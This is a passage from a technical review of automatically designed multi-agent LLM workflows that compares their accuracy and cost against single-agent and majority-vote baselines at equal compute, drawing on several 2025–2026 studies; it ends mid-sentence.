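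Flow, an earlier system, revises its task graph during a run but doesn't search over code. It used 42,699 tokens per question, almost exactly as many as HierFlow with a fixed graph, so comparing the two helps to separate the effect of planning from that of compute. The fixed-graph HierFlow, which used its tokens to search for better code, solved 246 problems, while Flow solved 234. The systems differ in other ways, but the result suggests that tokens are better used to improve how each subtask is executed than to keep revising the plan.

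The code search runs programs in a sandbox, reviews and revises them, and can merge several solutions. Li and colleagues didn't remove these steps one at a time, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the gain comes from running code and how much from further attempts.

The gate saves money but doesn't improve accuracy. Without it, HierFlow solved seven more problems at 35 percent higher cost. The choice of evaluator made little difference to accuracy. Replacing GPT-4o mini, the default, with Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-Reasoner raised the number of solved problems by at most four. The default evaluator's decisions to accept or reject a program matched the correctness of the final answer 86 percent of the time, so it may already have been good enough.

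All of these differences are small compared with the sampling error. Even the 24-problem drop from removing the code search is only about 1.5 standard errors if the scores are independent. Li and colleagues also tested the components on only one benchmark. The order of importance is plausible, but it could change on another set of problems.

### Better instructions or a better arrangement?

MASS is a natural place to look for the answer because it optimizes instructions and topology in separate stages. Zhou and colleagues measured the average score after each stage on eight tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They started from a single agent whose prompt an automatic optimizer had already improved:

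| Stage | Approximate gain over the previous step | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize prompts inside each building block | 6 points | Instructions, but also the number of agents |
| Search for an arrangement | 3 points | Topology, and often the number of agents |
| Optimize prompts across the whole workflow | 2 points | Instructions only |

The first and last stages, which optimize instructions, account for eight of the eleven points. Some of the first stage's six points may come from extra calls rather than better prompts, because a building block such as debate already contains several agents. The last stage is the cleanest test of prompts because it changes only the wording and keeps the arrangement fixed. Its gain shows that better instructions still help after the topology search has finished.

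Zhou and colleagues found that the search for an arrangement did worse when they skipped the first round of prompt optimization or stopped pruning unhelpful blocks. This makes sense, since a poor result from debating agents with bad instructions doesn't show that debate itself is a bad idea. The 3-point gain therefore doesn't measure what topology search would add to an untuned system.

In AFlow's ablation, Zhang and colleagues ran the search on GSM8K with and without its ready-made operators. Without them, the designer model had to build every step from basic custom calls. The best resulting workflow scored 93.1 percent, compared with 93.5 percent for the full system and 92.7 percent for a direct prompt. The operators therefore added about four correct answers out of 1,055 problems. They also helped the search reach good workflows in fewer rounds.

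GSM8K is a poor benchmark for this test, though, because GPT-4o mini solves most of its problems with a direct prompt, so no component could add much. The operators should matter more on MATH and MBPP, where AFlow used them to run code. An ablation on those two datasets could show whether AFlow's larger gains come mainly from code execution.

Even without operators, the designer produced steps that generate several answers and combine them, so it evidently didn't need a ready-made version of this technique. Other common ideas were less useful. One edit in the GSM8K search added a reviewer that changed the answers without further reasoning, and accuracy fell.

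Some of what AFlow finds is specific to the model that runs the workflow. Zhang and colleagues ran a HumanEval workflow that AFlow had found with GPT-4o mini on three other models. It beat a direct prompt on all three, by 2.3 to 5.3 points, so some of its benefit transfers between models. But GPT-4o mini scored 90.8 percent with a workflow that AFlow had found for DeepSeek-V2.5, compared with 94.7 percent with its own workflow and 91.6 percent with plain self-consistency. These differences amount to only a few problems, but they are consistent with the MASS finding that an arrangement works best with instructions that suit the model.

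### Do specialist roles help?

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) re-ran six automatic multi-agent systems and examined what their agents did. One was DyLAN, in which a team of agents answers a question over up to three rounds. Each team had one general assistant and three experts, whose roles GPT-5 wrote for each benchmark. For graduate-level science questions, the experts were a theoretical physicist, a molecular chemist and a cellular biologist.

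To test whether these roles mattered, Jwalapuram and colleagues compared the expert team with a team of randomly chosen default roles and a team of identical assistants. With GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the assistants scored highest, at 54.4 percent against 53.4 percent for the experts. That difference is far too small to show that assistants are better, because one point is less than two of the 166 test questions and DyLAN's score varied by about 1.6 points between runs. But if specialization were an important source of accuracy, the expert team should have had a clear lead.

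The agents also had few disagreements for their expertise to resolve. They all gave the same answer immediately in about 70 percent of cases with GPT-4o and in more than 90 percent with GPT-5. In those cases, DyLAN works like self-consistency with a unanimous vote. The agents can also agree on a wrong answer, because those playing physicist and biologist run on the same model and share its mistakes. If the GPT-4o figure also comes from GPQA Diamond, where the team is right on about 54 percent of questions, the agents must be unanimously wrong on at least about 16 percent.

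DyLAN also scores each agent's importance and uses the scores to choose which agents stay on the team. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that the first agent in the list tended to rank highest, regardless of its role or model. The bias was slight, but it is another reason to doubt that DyLAN selects agents for their expertise.

These results are about job titles more than instructions. Most of the expert prompts describe a person's knowledge, such as deep familiarity with shapes and dimensions, and give little guidance on how to solve the problem. Even the assistant's prompt describes it as super-intelligent. A prompt that lists the steps of a calculation or the errors to look for could still help. HALO's role-design agents write prompts for a specific subtask, so the DyLAN test doesn't show whether those prompts help. A good first experiment would be to give every HALO worker the same general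 prompt.

A role can also matter when it changes what an agent sees or can do. For example, an agent that runs tests has information the other agents lack. Three agents don't get this advantage if they use the same model, receive the same question, have no tools and differ only in their prompts.

### What do the searches settle on?

Jwalapuram and colleagues also inspected the 14 final workflows that AFlow produced when they ran it with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on five datasets (one combination was not feasible). Seven of the workflows sent the model the same request three times and then combined the answers. Four of those seven scored below self-consistency with five samples.

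AFlow had searched for up to 20 rounds and found a method that anyone could have written in a few lines. The method sometimes lost to self-consistency, which is unsurprising because three samples are usually worse than five. AFlow's original settings use a temperature of 0 for OpenAI models. If Jwalapuram and colleagues kept that setting for GPT-4o, the three answers would have been nearly identical, and combining them would have helped little.

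But AFlow had little chance to find anything else in this experiment. Its only operators were a custom call, a step-by-step answer and an ensemble. It lacked the programmer and test operators, which seem to have produced its best results on mathematics and code. Four of the five validation sets had 32 questions and the fifth had 16, compared with 119 in the original MATH search. If a workflow's true accuracy is 85 percent, its score on 32 questions has a standard error of about 6 points. A search can't reliably identify a slightly better workflow with so little data, so falling back on repeated sampling is a reasonable outcome.

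ADAS can write arbitrary code, so its designs are a better test of whether a search finds new ways for agents to work together. Jwalapuram and colleagues sorted the designs by the patterns they contained, such as voting, verification and aggregation. On GPQA Diamond, designs with voting averaged 82.19 percent, 1.34 points above the average of all designs. The more specialized patterns made almost no difference. Voting was the only clear positive signal, but it was weak, because 1.34 points is less than half a question on a 32-question validation set.

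Validation accuracy in the ADAS search also often peaked early and then fell. The original ADAS paper had reported better and better designs on a set of visual puzzles. Jwalapuram and colleagues learned from its authors that these results came from scoring every candidate on the test set and reporting the best. Some of the apparent progress could therefore come from picking the highest of many noisy scores rather than from better designs.

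MaAS and MAS-Orchestra are supposed to adapt the workflow to each question, so the important thing is which steps they choose. For MaAS with GPT-5, the shares of all activated steps were as follows, in percent:

| Step | GPQA Diamond | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 24.1 | 74.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 | 5.2 |
| Several step-by-step attempts | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| Vote over candidates | 14.8 | 5.6 |
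| Critique and revise | 14.2 | 6.9 |
| Stop early | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| *Average calls per question* | *6.0* | *1.4* |

On GPQA Diamond, MaAS spread its choices fairly evenly over the six options, much as it does before training. On BrowseComp-Plus, it mostly chose to answer directly. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute both patterns to the way MaAS learns. It samples four workflows per question and compares their accuracy and cost. When the model is strong enough that all four are right, the workflows differ only in cost, and if their costs are also similar, MaAS learns almost nothing.

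They describe this as a collapse, which seems right for GPQA Diamond but too harsh for BrowseComp-Plus. Taking five samples instead of one improved GPT-5's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus by less than a point, so a system that penalizes cost should choose short workflows there. The training was also brief, with one round and 32 validation questions for each of these two benchmarks. It would take a breakdown by question, rather than average shares, to tell whether MaAS gave harder questions more steps.

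MAS-Orchestra could choose among four kinds of agent. In the table, "reflexion" means an agent that criticizes its own answer and tries again, and SMFR is a set of synthetic stock-trading problems that Jwalapuram and colleagues created. The figures are percentages of the agents selected:

| Benchmark | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-consistency | Reflexion | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.1 | 84.9 |
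| HLE-Maths | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 79.2 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 0.3 | 0.0 | 56.0 | 43.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.7 | 61.3 |
| SMFR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.1 | 28.9 |

The system never chose self-consistency and almost never chose a single line of reasoning, even though some questions must have been easy enough for one attempt. It had learned to use the two more elaborate options regardless of the task, though debate's share varied from 29 percent on SMFR to 85 percent on GPQA Diamond.

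Jwalapuram and colleagues also object that MAS-Orchestra used debate more on GPQA Diamond than on the harder HLE-Maths. This is weak evidence that it chooses poorly, because the gap is only 5.7 points and a harder question doesn't necessarily need debate. The stronger evidence is that it didn't use the options that require less compute. However, Jwalapuram and colleagues tested the released orchestrator without retraining it, so its preference may reflect the problems it was trained on.

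### Patterns in 28,568 workflows

A search normally keeps only the best workflow. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept every workflow and looked for features associated with higher scores. They modified AFlow to build workflows from six communication patterns and ran it on 26 kinds of logic puzzle, including Sudoku and magic squares. GPT-5.4 designed the workflows, and two smaller versions of it carried them out. The agents had no tools, and software checked every answer.

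The searches produced 28,568 working programs. A coding agent then proposed features of the code and prompts that might predict the score, such as the first pattern in the workflow or the length of the prompts. Cadet and colleagues split the data by search, so that workflows descended from the same ancestor couldn't appear in both the training and test sets. They tested the proposed features on searches the coding agent had never seen.

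The average score and cost of the workflows that contain each pattern give a rough picture. Scores run from 0 to 1, and costs are for a set of 20 puzzles:

| Pattern | How the agents work | Average score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One agent follows a chain of prompts | 0.14 | $0.14 |
| Star | Workers answer separately, then one agent combines the answers | 0.16 | $0.13 |
| Star with coordinator | A coordinator directs separate workers over several rounds | 0.16 | $0.24 |
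| Debate | Workers read one another's answers and revise their own | 0.18 | $0.13 |
| Debate with moderator | The same, with a moderator after each round | 0.19 | $0.19 |
| Shared memory | Workers take turns adding to one document | 0.23 | $0.25 |

Shared memory did best. On the held-out searches, workflows that used it scored 0.135 higher on the median puzzle than those without it, a large difference when the average score is only 0.17. Cadet and colleagues present this as an advantage over debate, but the comparison group includes every workflow without shared memory, not just debates.

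Shared memory also costs about twice as much, partly because each worker has to read a growing document. The extra spending doesn't seem to fully explain the higher scores, since workflows with a coordinator cost nearly as much and scored no better than a plain star. The shared document may help on these puzzles because it lets each agent build on earlier deductions, while every worker in a star has to start from the beginning.

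The second pattern is that workflows that started with a star scored 0.045 lower than the others in the median puzzle. In a star, several workers answer independently and another agent combines the results. This is close to voting, which Jwalapuram and colleagues found was the most useful part of ADAS designs, so the two findings appear to conflict.

The two findings probably reflect different conditions. The puzzle workers ran at a temperature of 0, so workers with the same prompt would give nearly the same answer, leaving the last agent little to choose between. Accuracy on the puzzles was also very low, and voting can do harm when the model's most common answer is wrong. ADAS with GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond had neither problem to the same degree. Cadet and colleagues also compared the star with other multi-step workflows, not with a single call.

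Third, workflows with longer prompts than the median for their puzzle scored 0.118 higher on the held-out searches, and they scored higher in all 13 puzzles tested. Workflows with more placeholders, the slots that insert the question or earlier results into a prompt, scored 0.059 higher. Features of the communication pattern alone explained 52 percent of the variation in scores on the validation searches, and adding features of the prompts raised this to 64 percent. Together with the last stage of MASS, these results give good reason to think that comparing topologies can mislead if the comparison ignores what the agents' prompts contain.

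Prompt length may partly reflect how far AFlow's search had progressed. Later workflows descend from parents that already scored well, and their prompts have probably grown through repeated editing. The link between length and score therefore doesn't show that longer prompts cause better answers, and Cadet and colleagues don't claim that it does. In an early trial, the coding agent used the round number to predict scores, so they had to hide it. Prompt length can still carry some of the same information.

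The placeholder count has a similar problem, because a workflow with more prompts usually has more placeholders. Placeholders could still plausibly help, since an agent can only use the information it receives. The prompts for HALO's workers contain neither the original question nor the record of earlier results. Adding both would be an easy way to test the value of context without adding agents or calls.

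## Do the gains survive a comparison at equal compute?

Most of the gains do not survive a comparison at equal compute. When a single model can use as much compute as a team, through repeated attempts or longer reasoning, most teams score about the same as the single model or a few points lower. The exceptions are mainly on very hard mathematics and a few reasoning and retrieval tasks, but in many of them the team still used more compute. Much of the evidence comes from hand-built debates, so it is less informative about workflows found by a search.

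The usual comparison with a single model call can't show whether the gains would survive at equal compute. Five agents that exchange messages for three rounds make 15 calls. If they beat a single call, the gain may come from the messages or just from the extra calls.

### Compute and coordination

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates the two effects. (PACE stands for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation.) Let p_team be the accuracy of the team, p_single the accuracy of one call, and B the team's whole budget. Then

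p_team − p_single = [p_team − f(B)] + [f(B) − p_single].

Here f(B) is the highest accuracy that the same models and tools could reach on budget B if no agent read another's output. The models could vote over independent attempts, reason for longer in one attempt, or vote over several long attempts. The first bracket is the effect of coordination, and the second is the effect of extra compute.

Nobody can measure f(B) directly, since that would mean trying every such method, so researchers use a specific method as the baseline, usually self-consistency. A baseline that stays within the budget can score at most f(B), so the measured coordination effect is, if anything, too favourable to the team.

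Under this accounting, debate lowered accuracy in an experiment by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025). Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, one attempt scored 67.0 percent and a two-round debate among five agents scored 71.5 percent, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a vote over the answers that the five agents gave before they read one another's work scored 74.7 percent. Before rounding, taking five attempts and voting added 7.6 points, and the debate lost 3.1 of them. The vote also used less compute, because the debate had to produce those five answers anyway, so anyone who runs a debate can compute this baseline without another model call.

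Multi-agent teams and baselines rarely use exactly the same amount of compute, but comparing them can still be informative. If a baseline uses no more compute than the team and scores at least as well, that rules out a gain from coordination. The team can be credited with a gain only if it beats a baseline that uses at least as much compute. Otherwise, the extra compute could explain its higher score.

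### How many votes does a debate cost?

Counting calls understates the cost of a debate, because the agents also have to read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent attempts that use as many tokens as one debate:

k = KT + (T − 1) K (K − 1) r.

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of an ordinary call's tokens that are output. The term KT is the number of calls. The other term covers the extra reading from the second round on, when each agent reads the other K − 1 agents' answers from the previous round.

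Take three agents who debate for two rounds, with a question of 500 tokens and answers of 500 tokens, so r = 0.5:

| Round | Tokens per call | Calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: read the question, write an answer | 500 + 500 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 2: reread the question, read two answers, write a new one | 500 + 1,000 + 500 | 3 | 6,000 |

The debate uses 9,000 tokens and one independent attempt uses 1,000, so the debate uses as many tokens as nine independent attempts. The formula gives the same result, 6 + 6 × 0.5 = 9.

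A fair baseline for this debate is therefore a vote over nine answers, which can be much more accurate than a vote over three. If attempts are independent and all wrong attempts agree, a model that is right 60 percent of the time reaches 65 percent with three votes and 73 percent with nine. A debate that scored 70 percent would beat the three-answer vote but lose to the nine-answer vote.

Compute use rises quickly with the number of agents. With r = 0.5, five agents over three rounds use as much compute as 35 attempts, or more than 50 if every agent rereads the whole discussion each time.

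Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate of this size with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The debate used about as many tokens as 22 single attempts, presumably because the answers were short compared with the prompts. It scored 56.7 percent, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1 percent with 29 percent fewer tokens. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate, so a small benefit from debate is still possible.

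Agents can also adopt mistakes from one another's answers. The debaters ended up unanimous but wrong on 16.4 percent of questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent attempts.

### Six automatic systems against a five-answer vote

Jwalapuram and colleagues made the most direct test of automatically designed workflows. Their audit compared six systems (DyLAN, AFlow, ADAS, MaAS, MAS-Orchestra and MAS-Zero) with self-consistency over five answers, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. MAS-Zero designs a workflow for each question without labelled examples. It tries four standard methods, then five rounds of new designs, and a verifier picks one of the nine answers.

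The table gives accuracy in percent and total cost in dollars with GPT-5. The costs include any search and validation as well as the test questions. Each benchmark had 166 to 168 test questions, except BrowseComp-Plus, which had 268.

| System | GPQA Diamond | HLE-Maths | SWE-bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 87.1 ($7) | 29.9 ($34) | 43.9 ($15) | 83.3 ($13) |
| Vote over five answers | 87.4 ($46) | 33.9 ($116) | 57.1 ($286) | 83.9 ($67) |
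| DyLAN | 82.3 ($38) | 35.5 ($115) | 56.0 ($227) | 76.2 ($46) |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8 ($637) | 38.2 ($1,288) | 45.5 ($998) | 71.6 ($1,370) |
| AFlow | 84.1 ($275) | 32.7 ($785) | 39.1 ($998) | 75.8 ($190) |
| ADAS | 85.2 ($832) | 34.6 ($847) | 27.2 ($125) | 67.6 ($650) |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5 ($42) | 37.6 ($147) | 41.8 ($84) | 77.9 ($87) |

Voting scored highest on three of the four benchmarks. MaAS came close to it on GPQA Diamond, with 87.0 percent for $39, and on BrowseComp-Plus, with 81.6 percent for $126, but scored only 32.7 percent on SWE-bench Lite. On BrowseComp-Plus, even a single answer scored higher than every team and cost less.

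The teams fared no better with the weaker GPT-4o. Voting scored highest on HLE-Maths, SWE-bench Lite and BrowseComp-Plus. Using a better model helped far more than arranging calls to a weaker one. On GPQA Diamond, AFlow with GPT-4o scored 52.0 percent for $131, while GPT-5 answering each question once scored 87.1 percent for $7.

MAS-Zero and ADAS cost about ten times as much as voting on some benchmarks, a ratio that Jwalapuram and colleagues say is common for multi-agent teams. But DyLAN, MaAS and MAS-Orchestra all cost less than voting on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5. The high costs come mostly from systems that search for a workflow, and they depend on whether the system searches once or for every question.

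### Where the teams came out ahead

The clearest exception is HLE-Maths with GPT-5, where MAS-Zero scored 38.2 percent, 4.3 points above voting, at about eleven times the cost. Nobody tested a vote over roughly 55 answers per question, which would have cost about the same. The lead is also only about seven questions out of 168, less than one standard error if the two scores are independent.

MAS-Orchestra's result is more interesting because its cost was close to that of voting. It scored 3.7 points above voting for 27 percent more money, about the price of one or two extra votes per question. That figure excludes the cost of training the orchestrator, which had already been released. DyLAN scored 1.6 points above voting at almost the same cost. Each lead is too small to establish much by itself, and they aren't independent confirmations because all the systems answered the same questions.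 Still, I would expect a real benefit to appear first on these problems, because GPT-5 gets most of them wrong and extra compute clearly helps it.

Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that teams help only when the underlying model is competent enough. Their HLE-Maths results fit this, since every GPT-4o system scored below 5 percent. But a strong model isn't always enough, as GPT-5 gained nothing from teams on GPQA Diamond.

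DyLAN was often cheaper than voting. On GPQA Diamond, it cost 19 to 53 percent less with all four models, and its average accuracy was about the same. It scored 4.2 points higher than voting with both GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 points lower with GPT-4o and 5.0 points lower with GPT-5. The saving probably comes from stopping as soon as enough agents agree. Self-consistency could do the same by sampling a few answers first and sampling more only if they differ.

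### How fair was the vote?

The audit favours the single agent because, according to the caption of its results table, it reports the best single-answer and voting scores observed across the entries for the different systems. If six equally good baselines had scores that typically varied by one point, the best would be expected to be about 1.3 points above their average. A bias of that size could explain MaAS's 0.4-point deficit on GPQA Diamond, but not the 8-point deficits of AFlow and DyLAN on BrowseComp-Plus.

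The SWE-bench Lite baseline is harder to interpret. Jwalapuram and colleagues describe a majority vote over five samples on every dataset, but correct patches rarely match word for word, and they don't explain how they counted votes for patches, either in the paper or on the project page. Voting with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite also cost 19 times as much as one answer, though five attempts should cost about five times as much.

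The missing detail matters because the vote raised GPT-5's score by 13 points. If a model read the five patches and chose one, the baseline was a small multi-agent system by PACE's definition, because one call read the output of others. The result would still show that a simple arrangement beats an elaborate one, but not that communication is useless for software repair.

### One agent with tools

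Another way to give a single agent more compute is to let it work longer. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) let its single agent take up to 15 steps and run Python. Fu and colleagues built a test framework, BenchAgent, and reimplemented six team designs on it with the same model (GPT-4.1), tools and grading. They ran each system three times on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks.

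The single agent solved 76.65 percent. EvoAgent, which evolves the instructions of its agents, solved 79.70 percent and was ahead in all three runs. The other five teams were 1.71 to 8.76 points behind the single agent. EvoAgent used 27 percent more tokens overall, which might seem to explain its lead, but the separate benchmarks point the other way:

| Benchmark | Single agent | EvoAgent | Tokens per problem, single | Tokens per problem, EvoAgent |
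|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 78.3 | 94.6 | 13,052 | 8,777 |
| HotpotQA | 63.1 | 69.8 | 77,984 | 68,631 |
| DROP | 90.2 | 94.5 | 7,945 | 5,316 |
| MBPP | 68.5 | 72.2 | 13,987 | 32,078 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 63.1 | 65.6 | 16,141 | 17,562 |
| GSM8K | 94.2 | 94.0 | 5,758 | 6,934 |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.3 | 85.8 | 31,859 | 31,844 |
| HumanEval | 85.0 | 81.2 | 17,277 | 28,274 |
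| MATH | 67.7 | 62.8 | 20,787 | 65,556 |
| AIME | 48.9 | 36.7 | 61,904 | 89,705 |

EvoAgent's three largest gains came on benchmarks where it used fewer tokens than the single agent, so extra compute can't explain them. It therefore had a real advantage over this particular agent on reasoning and reading tasks. On MATH, it used three times as many tokens and scored 4.9 points lower. Its coding results were mixed.

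BBH accounts for about 65 of the 101 extra problems that EvoAgent solved in an average run. Without BBH, EvoAgent's lead would shrink from 3.05 to about 1.2 points. The 16-point gain on BBH, achieved with a third fewer tokens, could reflect better reasoning or a better match to the answer format, and an ablation would be needed to separate the two.

CAMEL and Jarvis, a system in which a controller plans the work and hands it to executors, scored 7 to 8 points below the single agent but used only about a third as many tokens. A single agent held to their budget might have done badly too. ChatEval, a debate among agents with assigned roles, finished 1.7 points behind the single agent even though it used 4.3 times as many tokens, so a smaller budget can't explain its lower score.

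Fu and colleagues found one reason ChatEval performed poorly for the compute it used. On 371 GSM8K problems, they compared the first agent's initial answer with the team's final one. The team corrected 6 wrong answers but changed 36 right answers to wrong ones. In some cases an agent's reply still contained the correct answer, but it was lost before the final output.

BenchAgent's teams did better on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web searches and work with files. Jarvis solved 46.7 percent, against 37.6 percent for the single agent, and used 28 percent fewer tokens. But this was a single run, and when Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-32B, every team did worse than the single agent.

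The framework limits the steps of each agent rather than the tokens of the whole system, so a team of several agents can use more tokens than a single agent. It also has no voting baseline. The results are therefore good evidence about complete systems under the same conditions, but they don't measure the gain from coordination at equal compute.

### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, came closer to a comparison at equal compute. They gave one agent and five hand-built teams of agents the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts.

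The main team had a planner that split the question into steps, workers that carried out the steps in order, and a final agent that combined the results. Others used debate, parallel roles, parallel subtasks or a judge that picked among independent answers. The average accuracy over all models and both datasets was, in percent:

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Planner and sequential workers | Debate | Parallel roles |
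|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 39.8 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.7 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.3 |

The single agent had the highest average accuracy at every limit from 500 tokens up. Debate and parallel roles almost caught up at the higher limits, but they used more tokens. With the DeepSeek model on FRAMES and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single agent used an average of 960 thinking tokens and reached 45.6 percent accuracy, while debate used 2,496 and reached 44.4 percent. The result holds even though the methods used different amounts of compute under the same limit, because a single agent that does as well with fewer tokens is enough to rule out a gain.

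The planner and sequential workers stayed about four points behind the single agent, which counts against decomposition on this kind of question. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, Tran and Kiela counted 124 questions that only the single agent answered correctly and 72 that only the team did. Chance is very unlikely to produce a split that uneven. The team considered about twice as many names and places in its reasoning, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent missed. More often, it drifted from the conditions in the question. In 23 of its losses, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

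The teams' large lead at 100 tokens comes mostly from using more tokens than the budget set. Google treats a thinking budget for Gemini as a guide rather than a strict limit, and a team can exceed it on every call. On FRAMES with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the planner and its workers scored 65.4 percent against 36.8 for the single agent, but they used 281 thinking tokens by Google's count, compared with 84. The gaps at 100 tokens were much smaller for the open models, where the limits held.

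Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is a more serious exception. At a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0 percent and the single agent scored 41.9 percent. But debate used about three times as many thinking tokens (4,644 against 1,526), so this case is also unresolved. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to list ambiguities and possible interpretations before answering, it scored 45.5 percent with 2,260 tokens, so a better prompt provided most of debate's advantage. However, Google's token counts are unreliable and can be several times larger than the visible reasoning.

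Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect these results. Let C be everything in the single agent's context, Y the correct answer, and M the messages that agents pass to one another. Since the agents compute M from C, the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I(Y; M) measures how much the messages reveal about the answer. Summaries passed between agents can lose information, but they can't add any.

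This argument assumes an ideal reader that extracts everything its context implies. For such a reader, the question "What is 17 × 23?" already contains all the information in the answer, and working it out on paper adds nothing. Real models do better when they write out their working, so messages between agents could help for the same reason. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result and points out that it doesn't show whether debate or voting does better at equal token use, which only experiments can settle.

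The theory does predict that teams become more competitive when a single agent can't use its context well. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3-30B by corrupting the input. When they replaced 70 percent of the tokens with random ones, the planner and its workers did better than the single agent. But the single agent was slightly ahead when they deleted 70 percent of the tokens or added irrelevant sentences.

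### Nine studies together

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected results from nine published studies, including the six-system audit and the experiments on thinking tokens. They cover 516 multi-agent configurations. The average difference between team and baseline depends on which baseline the studies used:

| Baseline | Comparisons | Team minus baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 358 | −3.2 |
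| Several independent answers | 360 | −5.1 |
| A matched or capped resource | 114 | −1.2 |
| The previous two rows combined | 474 | −4.2 |

On average, the teams did worse than a single answer even before any correction for compute. Many of these designs would be poor choices at any compute budget. Of the 123 apparent wins over a single answer that could be checked against several independent answers, 53 disappeared. Only 15 of those 53 had been clearly larger than chance, so noise as well as extra compute accounted for many of them. The other 70 survived, but often against a baseline that used less compute than the team.

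The comparisons with matched or capped resources show the smallest deficit, but they come from only two studies. Most are from Tran and Kiela, and the 100-token limit raises their average. Without that limit, the two team designs in the synthesis would be about 2.4 points behind instead of 0.7.

The combined figure of −4.2 points isn't a reliable average for the whole field, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi didn't choose the nine studies at random and six of them are sceptical audits. One study also supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. Results can depend heavily on which study is chosen. MAS-Orchestra's developers reported an average gain of 8.9 points, while a later audit found a loss of 2.4. An exploratory statistical model of the nine studies suggests a new study could still find a small advantage, of up to about 3 points for a baseline that scores 50 percent.

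The synthesis also has much better coverage of debate than of workflow search. Four studies of debate supply 224 of the 474 comparisons with stronger baselines. Two studies of automatically designed systems, the audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues and the MAS-Orchestra paper, supply 136. Their averages are −4.1 and −7.0 points, consistent with the overall result. But the audit's figure includes the best-observed baselines, and its AFlow runs lacked the operators for executing code. A search that can find and use such tools could do better than this collection's average suggests.

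### Which costs should count?

A fair objection is that Jwalapuram and colleagues count all of the search compute against a test of a few hundred questions. AFlow, ADAS and MaAS search only once, so the search would add little compute per question over a million similar questions.

Spreading the search cost over many questions makes AFlow affordable on GPQA Diamond, but not a better choice than voting. With GPT-5, the search cost most of the $275 and produced a workflow that generates three answers and combines them with a fourth call. If each of these calls costs as much as one vote, the workflow costs about 22 cents per question, compared with 28 cents for a five-answer vote. The savings would then cover the cost of the search after about 4,250 questions. But the workflow scored 3.2 points lower than the five-answer vote, and a four-answer vote would cost the same per question as the workflow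 and need no search.

This defence doesn't apply to MAS-Zero, which designs a new workflow for every question. Its elevenfold cost on HLE-Maths would stay the same however many questions it answered.

Leaving the search out of the analysis also makes it easier to mistake a workflow that scored well by chance for a good one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated 20 workflows with no real advantage. An analysis that ignored the search reported a gain 24.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent for a nested analysis that accounted for it.

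The ranking of systems can also depend on whether compute is measured in tokens, dollars or time. The three-agent debate used as many tokens as nine single-agent attempts, but much of the extra use was input tokens, which providers usually charge less for than output tokens. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the debate costs the same as 7.2 attempts. A comparison at equal tokens would then give the single agent a larger dollar budget than the team.

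Voting is faster than debate because all nine attempts can run at once, while the second round of a debate has to wait for the first. A team could also be faster than a single agent that reasons for a long time, if the team splits the work into independent parts. None of these experiments fully compares accuracy and waiting time, so a team that is less accurate at equal compute could still be the right choice for someone who needs the answer quickly.

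## Can one agent carry out the same workflow alone?

One agent can usually carry out the whole workflow if all the agents use the same model and the steps happen one after another. Most of a team's benefit may come from its plan of steps rather than from having separate agents carry them out. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* tested this by having one agent adopt each role in turn within a single conversation. The single agent scored close to the team on most benchmarks. But one agent can't replace a team that uses different models, works on several steps at once, or hides information from some of its members.

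### The simulation argument

At each step, a workflow picks a role and sends that role's prompt, with the history so far, to a model. If every role uses the same model, it makes no difference whether the program calls it "planner" or "checker", because the same input gives the same distribution of outputs. Let p_t be the prompt of the role chosen at step t, h_{t−1} the history before that step, and b the shared model. The team and the single agent both draw their next message from

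b(· | p_t, h_{t−1}).

According to the proposition in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, their complete transcripts then have the same probability distribution under three conditions:

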